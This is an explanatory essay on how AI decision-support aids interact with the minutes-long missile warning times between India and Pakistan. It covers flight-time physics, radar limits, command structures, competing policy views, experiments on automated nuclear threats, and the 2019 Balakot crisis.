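# AI decision aids and minutes-long warning between neighbouring nuclear states

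## Missile flight times between India and Pakistan and the AI aids that work within them

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, most of them over Kashmir, which both claim, and both have been openly nuclear-armed since their tests of 1998. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170. The physicist Zia Mian points out in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons* that Pakistan is long and narrow and lies alongside the border, so Indian aircraft and missiles can easily reach all its cities and military sites. India has more depth, with a southern tip well over a thousand kilometres from the border, but its capital is in the north. A ballistic missile from either country could reach the other's capital in roughly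 five to eight minutes.

India and Pakistan are both adding artificial intelligence to intelligence, air defence and targeting. An AI aid is software that uses machine learning to detect, identify or locate objects, or to recommend actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Military writers call it an AI decision-support system. Whether such an aid helps or harms depends a good deal on how long its user has to think about its output. Warning time is the time between detecting a launched weapon and its arrival. The decision window is different: it is the time a person has to make a decision that can still affect the outcome. An air-defence crew's window is shorter than the warning time because an interceptor needs time to fly. A cabinet considering an air strike after a terrorist attack may have a window of a week or more, with no missile in the air.

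### How long a missile takes

The calculation behind the five-minute figure is more than twenty years old. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, started from Newton's laws and split the flight into its natural parts. A ballistic missile burns its fuel for a minute or two, then coasts with only gravity acting on it, then falls back through the atmosphere. Coasting takes up most of the flight and has the simplest mathematics. Over a few hundred kilometres one can treat the Earth as flat. If the missile also leaves at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed for a given distance, their formula for the coasting time amounts to

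T ≈ √(2d/g)

where d is the distance and g the acceleration of gravity. For the 581 kilometres from the Pakistani air base at Sargodha to New Delhi, this gives a little under six minutes. The authors then add a minute for the burn and a minute for re-entry.

| Launch point | Target | Distance (km) | Coasting time (s) | Whole flight (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargodha, Pakistan | New Delhi | 581 | 347 | 8 |
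| Agra, India | Lahore | 608 | 354 | 8 |
| Agra, India | Karachi | 1,128 | 484 | 10 |
| Sargodha, Pakistan | Mumbai | 1,470 | 553 | 11 |
| Near Karachi, Pakistan | Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 | 645 | 13 |

Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so it falls by a smaller proportion than distance does. The distance from Sargodha to Delhi is about 7% of a typical distance between American and Soviet missiles and their targets, but the flight takes about a quarter as long. The approximations introduce little error. On the shortest route, the simple formula is off by about ten seconds, and the Earth's rotation changes the flight time by about twelve.

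These figures assume that the attacker fires for maximum range. An attacker can shorten the flight by firing the missile lower and flatter, on a depressed trajectory. Air resistance then matters, so Mian and his co-authors solved the equations numerically for a hypothetical missile with roughly the range that outsiders attribute to Pakistan's Ghauri. On its flattest useful path, the missile covered 611 kilometres in 312 seconds and rose no higher than 54 kilometres. Fired for maximum range, it covered 1,082 kilometres in 556 seconds and climbed to 250 kilometres. The well-known 300 seconds is therefore a calculated minimum, based on assumed parameters, for an attack that sacrifices range to save time.

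In *Night of Murder*, an essay on the February 2019 crisis, Jeffrey Lewis writes that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and India's short-range Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Depressed trajectories would shorten both times. A Soviet intercontinental missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States, though one launched from a submarine on a depressed trajectory might have needed only ten. Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile arrived.

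Defenders also face weapons other than ballistic missiles. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of a supersonic missile at two to five minutes, and adds that speed is only part of the difficulty. Pakistan's Ababeel missile is designed to carry several warheads, which gives a defender more objects to sort out, and its sea-based Babur cruise missiles could come from an unexpected direction.

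### What radar and satellites can see

A defender has less warning time than the missile's full flight time, because a sensor must first detect the missile. India had bought the Green Pine radar from Israel by 2002. Its specifications were mostly secret, so Mian and colleagues estimated plausible ones from public information about American systems. They found that power was not the main obstacle to detection. In principle, such a radar could detect a whole missile, side-on and still burning, from almost 2,300 kilometres away, but a bare warhead approaching nose-first only from about 230.

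A ground radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, and it must also ignore the lowest few degrees of sky, where echoes from the ground swamp other signals. A radar at the Indian air base of Ambala would first detect a missile launched from Sargodha, 437 kilometres away, on a flat path towards Delhi about 87 seconds after launch, when the missile was some 30 kilometres up. It would take an estimated 20 seconds or so of further tracking to establish that the missile was heading for a target in India and was not one of Pakistan's frequent tests. About 110 of the 300 seconds of flight would then have passed, leaving about 200 for assessment, decision and response together.

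Mian and colleagues estimate that satellites would give India and Pakistan only 30 to 60 seconds more warning than radar. An infrared telescope in high orbit can spot a missile's exhaust once it climbs above the clouds, half a minute to a minute after launch. The same technology gave the United States and the Soviet Union several extra minutes. Neither India nor Pakistan had such satellites in 2003, and Indian industry is still working on the problem. In The Week's *Seconds matter* (2026), the head of the space company Digantara describes a planned space-based system and says that the interceptions of the 2025 conflict all relied on radar and came only as missiles re-entered the atmosphere. The company has a product to sell, so its account of the gap deserves some caution.

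Operators must also determine whether what the radar has detected is a missile. Lowering a radar's detection threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms from noise. A typical setting catches 90% of targets with a false-alarm probability of about one in ten million. That probability covers only electronic noise, but flocks of birds and patches of disturbed air also return real echoes. Satellite systems have misidentified sunlight glinting off clouds as rocket exhaust. Between 1977 and 1984, American systems produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, about 5% of which needed further analysis. In one case in 1980, the duty officers had three minutes to give a verdict but took eight to establish that the alarm was false.

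In the reconstruction of American procedure that the 2003 study follows, officers spend about the first four minutes on detection and assessment, and the president eventually has about ten minutes to deliberate. The equivalent Russian procedure allows three minutes for deliberation. The shortest missile flights between India and Pakistan leave no comparable time. Mian and colleagues write that warning times there are "at best enough for confirming the signals as genuine", and that any response would have to be fixed beforehand. They feared that this would draw both states towards launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when an attack has been detected but has not yet landed. In *When early warning is no warning*, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004) went on to propose that both states do without early-warning systems.

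### Three clocks

The physics behind the flight times is sound, but it shows only how fast a state would have to act if it wanted to act before impact. Discussion of "five minutes to decide" tends to confuse three different lengths of time.

Flight time limits how long a radar crew has to identify an object. The crew has seconds or minutes to work out what it is and where it is going, and an air-defence commander has about as long to decide whether to fire.

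Choosing a conventional military response takes hours, days or weeks. In 2025, militants attacked Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India responded with missile strikes on Pakistan in May. In between, leaders could ask for more intelligence, consult allies and change their minds.

Readying nuclear weapons and ordering their use is a separate process, and how long it takes is secret. Both states have traditionally practised recessed deterrence, keeping their nuclear weapons several preparatory steps away from use. A former head of Pakistan's missile-development complex said in 2013 that the country stores each warhead as three or four parts in separate locations and assembles it only "at the eleventh hour", according to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Analysts have long assumed that India also stores warheads apart from launchers.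 If these practices continue, even a leader who fully believed a warning could not fire back before the incoming missile arrived.

India and Pakistan may be keeping warheads separate from missiles less consistently than they did. Kristensen and Korda note that India has begun to keep missiles in sealed canisters and to send a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol, both of which suggest that warheads are already joined to missiles in peacetime. They think a single submarine may now carry a small number of warheads. Pakistani officials speak of an "operationally ready" capability, which seems inconsistent with storing warheads in pieces.

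Both countries field dual-capable missiles, which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and a radar track shows where a missile will land but not which kind of warhead it carries. A conventional strike on a base that also houses nuclear weapons can look like counterforce, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. An error made in seconds, or a target chosen over days, could therefore leave leaders with only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

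### Who decides

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. Mian describes the arrangements India set out in January 2003. A Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council under the prime minister, which alone can authorise use, and an Executive Council under the national security adviser. A Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons, and the rules provide for alternate chains of command if the usual one fails. The doctrine promises a credible minimum deterrent, no first use, and "massive" retaliation against a nuclear attack. India repeated the no-first-use pledge at the United Nations in October 2025, RNA Media reported. The pledge has an exception for attacks with other weapons of mass destruction, and SIPRI regards its conditions as uncertain. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang have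 deeper doubts about the pledge because they see signs in Indian debate of a growing interest in striking Pakistan's arsenal first. Many Indian experts reject this reading, but Lewis finds it persuasive.

Pakistan makes no such pledge. It publishes little official doctrine, so outsiders rely on speeches, especially those of Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once headed the Strategic Plans Division, which runs the arsenal. In May 2024 Kidwai said that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". The declared posture is full-spectrum deterrence, with weapons for battlefield, operational and strategic use at ranges from zero to 2,750 kilometres. It is meant partly to deter a fast conventional invasion that Pakistan believes India has planned. According to Kristensen and colleagues, a National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister decides on use. A constitutional amendment of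 November 2025 has made the chain of command less clear. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, and under the accompanying law the prime minister appoints a new Commander of the National Strategic Command on the army chief's recommendation, according to The Express Tribune. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) argues that the army chief now has full command over the Strategic Plans Division. An article in Asia Times calls the change organisational housekeeping that leaves nuclear authority in civilian hands. The two accounts may be describing different powers, since managing an arsenal is separate from authorising its use.

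Other nuclear-armed states also share borders. China borders Russia, North Korea and India, as well as territory that Pakistan administers and India claims, and Russia has a short border with North Korea. Of these pairs, India and China matter most to the India-Pakistan case. Their capitals lie about 3,800 kilometres apart, for which the full version of the 2003 formula gives a flight of nearly twenty minutes, though a missile based in western China would need less. China has some 620 warheads, most of them in storage, and is building both an early-warning system and large fields of missile silos. India's newer long-range weapons are mainly a response to China, but Pakistan sees them too. South Asian Voices (2026) argues that India's moves towards higher readiness inevitably alarm Pakistan, whatever their first purpose. Measures that give India more time against China may therefore leave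 India and Pakistan less time in a nuclear crisis with each other.

### Four kinds of aid

Arguments about military AI often go wrong because each side is thinking of a different system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a decisive objection to one system may not apply to another. Four kinds of aid matter here, and they are easiest to distinguish by their inputs and outputs.

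Warning and track identification uses radar echoes, heat signatures, speed, height and course to label each moving object as, for example, an airliner, drone, cruise missile or flock of birds, ideally with a probability attached. Some of this is much older than machine learning, since any modern radar measures speed and missiles fly much faster than birds. Learned models also recognise subtler patterns in the signal. This is the aid that has to work within the 200 seconds, and it can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real attack.

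Intelligence fusion combines many sources into a single picture. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-identification signals and social media posts. Palantir says it then tracks objects, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in ordinary language. Fusion can catch an error that a single sensor would miss, but it can also hide one if two sources that seem to agree share a fault. Mian and colleagues raised the same worry about combining radar with satellites.

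A target-location aid uses images, intercepted communications and records of movement to suggest places to strike, often as a ranked list. The best-known example is Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel says that a person must approve every strike. Such work usually follows the slower schedule of conventional planning, although a mobile missile launcher may soon move. Between nuclear neighbours, the particular danger is striking a launcher at the correct coordinates that turns out to have a nuclear role.

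Recommendation aids come closest to the decision itself. They take the picture built by the other aids, the state of one's own forces and the commander's aims, and produce a ranked list of possible actions. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its options can incline people to accept them, even when a human formally makes the decision. For instance, a list of five strikes leaves out the option of waiting unless someone has designed the system to include it.

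India reports having used AI aids in the fighting of May 2025. Much less is public about nuclear uses of AI. Kristensen and Korda write that AI in nuclear command and control is assumed to do mainly supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and to have no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. This assumption is hard to check in the region because India and China have released only limited official information about their nuclear command systems, according to SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

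Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, whether by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting correct machine advice. An aid has good calibration if its stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that of the tracks it rates 70% likely to be missiles, about 70% are. Good calibration is difficult when the base rate, meaning how common an event is before any particular alarm is considered, is close to zero. The American systems gave more than 20,000 warnings between 1977 and 1984, none of which was caused by an attack. Designers who distrust an aid's judgement in such conditions can build in deferral, which means the aid passes the case to a person or a slower check instead of judging it. Commanders can impose human confirmation, a rule that no action follows from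 an aid's output until a named person has approved it.

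## The main views on what AI aids should do

Hardly anyone wants software to decide by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. Pakistan wants binding limits on autonomous weapons and India prefers looser norms, but Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, points out that neither has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions. The dispute is about what comes before the decision, particularly what information software should give a radar crew, a targeting officer or a prime minister, and with how much confidence. Writers on the subject take roughly five positions, and several writers hold parts of more than one.

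### Better warning and more minutes

In a crisis, sensors can produce more data than a crew can read. A model can search that data faster and more thoroughly. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, a Chatham House article, Messmer (2025) argues that this could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how the gains might come about. Software can combine satellite, radar and other intelligence into one picture and discard false tracks. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Another program might compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest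 a fault.

Finding technical faults may be the most valuable of these, because such faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. If an aid could reliably do in seconds the check that took American officers eight minutes in 1980, it would calm a crisis without making anyone act faster, which is the strongest argument for using AI near nuclear weapons.

Officers who use aids for targeting tend to put more weight on speed. The American admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds" while humans still decide what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and adds that a team of 20 using an aid called Maven Smart System did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Indian Army officers have made a similar case since the fighting of May 2025.

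AI aids that save leaders time can make nuclear war less likely only if leaders use that time to think, and they may not. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the time saved to speed up their campaign. Aids like Maven were a large part of how they attacked thousands of targets in a short period, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

Messmer and Agahi are both optimistic, with reservations. Messmer recalls September 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. The system had in fact misread sunlight passing through clouds. Petrov relied on his knowledge of American strategy and of the system's immaturity, neither of which would have appeared in the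 sensor data. Few nuclear crises have happened, so a model would have little to learn from, and one trained on other kinds of crisis could misread the signals. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether the launch is a threat, which takes political and military context.

### Keeping AI away from warning and targeting

A faster aid on one side of the border also worries the other side. Khan expects that in a rapid exchange of fire, commanders who rely on automated air defence and AI-assisted targeting might have only seconds to verify a threat. A misread radar track, a faked signal or a swarm of drones could mislead them, and if they retaliate before checking, the fighting could escalate faster than political leaders can intervene. If both countries speed up, neither gains time to think, because each has to plan for the other's faster response.

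Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, argue that AI can raise nuclear risk even when it is not part of a nuclear system. They borrow a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, which data and physics can solve. Whether the other government intends to escalate is a mystery, since nobody can observe an intention directly. An aid may present both kinds of answer with the same confidence, and users who cannot see how it reached an answer have little basis for judging whether the answer is good. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in 2023 that decision-makers who turn to AI to reduce uncertainty take on a new uncertainty about whether the AI has failed.

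A precedent from before machine learning is VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop* that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

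If Pakistan's leaders believe that better surveillance lets India find their mobile missiles, they may feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them, even if the surveillance doesn't work. India's leaders may feel the same pressure if they believe Pakistan can find theirs. SIPRI notes that a successful strike on an enemy's nuclear forces still takes a great deal of firepower, with or without AI, so large and varied arsenals will probably stay safe for now. Small arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

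Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, go further and argue that even accurate information can lead to disaster. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to the ground war, as did 27.6% of a different group told it would kill 2 million. When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

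The survey respondents were members of the public, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a cabinet would vote. The effect of the menu matters more for AI aids, because a recommendation aid produces a menu of options, and in this experiment the menu changed respondents' choices even though every casualty figure was explicit.

Together, these arguments point towards keeping AI out of warning and targeting wherever nuclear forces are close by, but most of the people who make them do not call for that. SIPRI calls for caution, training standards and cross-checks between independent sources. Khan wants "pause-and-verify" rules, under which an automated air-defence system would need a second confirmation before engaging more targets during an ambiguous alert. Khan also wants a hotline for drone incidents and informal restraint on cyber operations near nuclear command systems. Lin says in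 slides for a Pugwash conference, *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), that adding AI does not necessarily improve or harm an application.

One possible reason for hesitating to exclude AI entirely is that the exclusion would be hard to define in South Asia. India and Pakistan mix nuclear and conventional forces, so a rule against AI anywhere near nuclear weapons would cover much of their air defence and a good part of their conventional targeting. Both militaries are already investing in AI for these purposes.

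### Rules for aids and their users

If militaries are going to use these aids anyway, they need ways to make sure the aids work as intended. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest that a commander ask what the aid is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how the operator and the machine perform together. The title refers to Croesus, an ancient king who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that doing so would destroy a great empire, not realising that the empire would be his own.

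Many aids work well only in conditions like those of their training. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail on pictures of Germany. Probasco and colleagues therefore want each aid to have a narrow, tested job, and they are wary of chatbots sold as all-purpose assistants because users will push them into untested tasks. They also separate physical prediction from human prediction, much as SIPRI does. An aid that computes a missile's impact point deserves more trust than one that forecasts an uprising, because the missile follows known physical laws and developers can test the aid. Some uncertainty will remain however much data anyone collects, just as a million tosses of a fair coin can make one very sure that the chance of heads is 50% without helping to predict the next toss.

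Their most specific advice is about wording. An aid might display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it might report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators. The second version shows the user where the number comes from and makes it natural to ask how many past cases there were. For a missile attack by one nuclear-armed neighbour on another's capital, there are none, and a bare percentage would hide this.

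Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations, all of which concern people and organisations more than software:

- Set criteria for when a unit may use an aid, and make the decision reversible if conditions change.
- Train operators and test them before they qualify, especially where the aid supports the use of weapons.
- Certify whole units repeatedly, using logs of how the aid has performed.
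- Appoint an AI safety officer in each unit.
- Record incidents and share at least some of them publicly, which might help a rival recognise an AI failure as a failure and not an attack.

A later version, CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, adds that commanders should prepare their forces to adjust an aid's software settings as their tolerance for risk changes. For an air-defence aid, this could mean using a different alarm threshold in a crisis than in peacetime. It is unclear whether the threshold should be higher or lower in a crisis, because a real attack is more likely then but a false alarm also does more damage.

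This approach also assumes that training works. An experiment by Kahn and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, since cadets at the American military academy at West Point relied on machine advice more appropriately than comparable civilians did. Formal rules lag behind the technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover aids that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action, and that policymakers have paid these aids little attention because they presume that a human remains in charge.

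Rules of this kind suit an aid that helps plan an air strike over several days, but they are harder to apply to a radar crew with 200 seconds. An operator with so little time has little use for a careful account of where a probability came from, so the aid and the crew's procedures must already include most of the precautions.

### Changing force postures instead of software

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana would say that no aid can fix the underlying problem. By their figures for the flat trajectory towards Delhi, a perfect aid would save at most the 20 seconds or so of tracking, and could not shorten the 87 seconds before the missile rises into the radar's view.

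Their remedy is to remove the need for a quick decision. If a state has no plan to launch on warning, a false alarm cannot trigger a launch, and leaders can wait to find out whether anything lands. They therefore proposed in 2004 that India and Pakistan do without early-warning systems. The plan works only if each government believes that enough of its weapons and chain of command would survive a first strike to retaliate. Better surveillance undermines that belief, so even people who hold this view have a reason to care about AI.

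SIPRI argues that storing warheads apart from their launchers lowers the risk that an AI-assisted mistake ends in nuclear use, because the weapons take longer to fire. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates asked all nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable.

Indian and Pakistani writers also argue about who is to blame for the short decision time. At a security conference in Singapore in May 2026, the Pakistani general Nauman Zakaria said that nuclear reaction times between the two countries had shrunk from minutes to seconds. He also said that technology is not destabilising in itself and that its effect depends on how states govern and use it. Anubhav Shankar Goswami, a doctoral researcher at Murdoch University, replied in ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both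 India and Pakistan* (2026). He accepts Zakaria's general principle but denies that the geography is unique, since nuclear missiles stationed within Europe also threatened to cut warning times there during the Cold War. He proposes judging a state's doctrines, deployments and technologies by whether they give its adversary more or less time to think.

Goswami applies this test to Pakistan's Babur-3, a nuclear-capable cruise missile with an estimated range of 450 kilometres that Pakistan will probably put on diesel-electric submarines. India could not then tell an ordinary Pakistani submarine from a nuclear-armed one, and Pakistan might take an ordinary submarine hunt as an attack on its deterrent. A classifier that identified the submarine correctly would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is about what the submarine carries. Goswami's test is a good one, but he applies it only to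 Pakistan, and India's sealed missile canisters also shorten the time between an order and a launch.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that, because warning times are short, the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by striking quickly. The Soviet Union had built a similar system, Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior officer in a bunker.

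Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use, in which a country hands the launch decision to a computer to make its nuclear threats more believable. Such threats are hard to believe when the other country can retaliate in kind, because carrying them out would be ruinous. The economist Thomas Schelling compared these contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might similarly force the other country to back down.

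Three experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Every participant first read a version with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO defied the warning. In one form of this threat, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, Putin had switched on an AI system that would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. To measure the threat's credibility, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning. To measure its effectiveness, they said whether Britain should defy it.

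The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. About half read an explicit threat involving the automated system, and about half read one in which Putin would decide. After the vague warning, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20% against 10.9%).

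The wording in that experiment was strong. Participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. A second experiment, in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, dropped that sentence. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its extra effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 117 members of the British Parliament for the third experiment. The members read both forms of the explicit threat in random order.

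| Average answer of the MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of the likelihood of nuclear use or of an accident, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), their shorter account for a general audience, they write that automated threats were more credible and made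 respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first experiment, which tested the public. Among the MPs, who are closer to actual decisions, only the finding about backing down held up, and the effect was small.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state might be tempted to build such a system, though they do not recommend it. They compare the scenario to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Pakistan also relies on threatening to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger conventional army, so it does face the credibility problem. But the British respondents were judging a Russian threat to a distant ally, and Indian leaders facing an attack on their own territory might be much less willing to back down. The respondents also read that intelligence agencies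 had confirmed the system was switched on, and a real adversary could seldom be so sure.

The steering wheel argument is about launch systems, but it is also relevant to AI aids, because a government that wants its threats believed has a reason to let its rival think that human judgement plays little part in its response to a warning. Every safeguard that the other writers recommend would weaken that impression if the rival knew about it.

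### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact and design.

1. Do minutes govern nuclear decisions? If leaders would wait for hours whatever the radar showed, then faster warning gains them little and a false alarm is less dangerous. The case for changing postures is strongest if they would not wait.
2. How do people use machine advice? Those who would keep AI out expect crews to defer to it under pressure. Those who would regulate it expect that training can produce users who neither obey it blindly nor ignore it.
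3. Can anyone trust the probabilities? Nobody has a record of nuclear attacks between neighbours against which to check an aid's calibration.
4. When should an aid stay silent? Withholding a doubtful alarm avoids panic, but a crew may take silence to mean that the sky is clear. For a recommendation aid, silence might mean declining to list strike options at all.
5. Is human confirmation real? Nearly everyone wants a person to approve what follows from an aid's output. Whether someone with a minute or two, and no independent source of information, can do more than agree is a separate matter.

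## The 2019 crisis and the stray missile of 2022

On 14 February 2019 Adil Ahmad Dar, a young man from Indian-administered Kashmir, drove a car full of explosives into a convoy of Indian paramilitary police near Pulwama, killing at least 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. Yusuf (2019), in *The Pulwama Crisis*, called the two weeks that followed the most dangerous India and Pakistan had been through since their nuclear tests. Three years later an Indian missile flew into Pakistan by accident. For both episodes there is a fairly detailed public record of who knew what and when, though the governments involved dispute much of it.

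### From Balakot to the captured pilot

India responded twelve days later. Before dawn on 26 February, its jets bombed what it described as a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp at Balakot. This was India's first strike on Pakistan outside the disputed territory of Kashmir since the 1971 war.

Pakistan's leaders knew that night that Indian aircraft had crossed the border, but they did not know what the bombs had hit. According to Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, they explicitly decided to wait for daylight before judging the damage. Pakistan believed one type of aircraft in the raid could carry nuclear weapons, so its leaders might have taken the raid for the start of an attack on their own forces. Moeed Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, so his account of Pakistani prudence deserves some caution, but it is supported by the fact that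 Pakistan did not reply until the following day.

India said it had killed more than 350 militants, but satellite images showed that the bombs had hit little more than vegetation, and India's foreign minister later acknowledged that no Pakistani citizens had died. If Pakistan had retaliated during the night, before daylight revealed the damage, it would have been responding to reports of a much worse attack than the one that had taken place.

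Pakistan's civilian and military leaders then chose a reply meant to be visible and harmless. The air force would pick out five targets, photograph them and drop its weapons about 500 yards away, in daylight. The operation led to an air battle on 27 February in which Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Abhinandan Varthaman. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, met the same day. The military's spokesman said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means."

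Each government had misread the others. In 2016 Pakistan denied that an Indian raid had happened, and Yusuf thinks India and the United States expected it to tolerate Balakot in the same way. Pakistan read too much into American statements of support for India. It had asked for a call between its foreign minister and the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and some in Islamabad wondered whether Washington was delaying the call to give India time to strike. Yusuf attributes the delay to bureaucracy. Better radar would not have corrected these mistakes, because they were about intentions.

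While Pakistan held the Indian pilot, India reportedly prepared to fire conventional missiles. Lewis notes that accounts put the number at six, nine or twelve, and that the threat may have been a bluff. Ajay Bisaria, then India's high commissioner in Islamabad, says there were nine and that Pakistan had credible information about them. Indian media reported six targets. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, later said he had been ready for a "night of murder" if Pakistan kept the pilot, and Pakistani officials said they would have retaliated threefold. The missiles could carry nuclear warheads, but Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistani decision-makers saw no real threat that India would fit them.

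Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, tried to telephone Modi during the crisis. According to Bisaria, the Indian side refused the call and suggested that Pakistan send any urgent message through him. On 28 February Khan announced in parliament that Pakistan would release the pilot, who went home the next day.

### The calls from Hanoi

Pompeo was in Hanoi on the night of 27 February for a summit with North Korea. In his memoir, which the BBC's Soutik Biswas summarises in *India and Pakistan came close to nuclear war*, he writes that aides woke him to speak to an Indian "counterpart". The counterpart believed that Pakistan had begun preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike, and said that India was considering escalating too. Pompeo urged him to wait while the Americans looked into it. He then reached Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, who denied it and believed that India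 was preparing its own nuclear weapons. By Pompeo's account, American officials took a few hours to persuade each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war.

If Pompeo's account is accurate, the two governments held the same false belief about each other on the same night. He does not explain what either belief was based on. Real evidence could have contributed to them, including a publicised meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command and India's reported preparation of dual-capable missiles. An intelligence-fusion aid might have detected both correctly, and an analyst combining them could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

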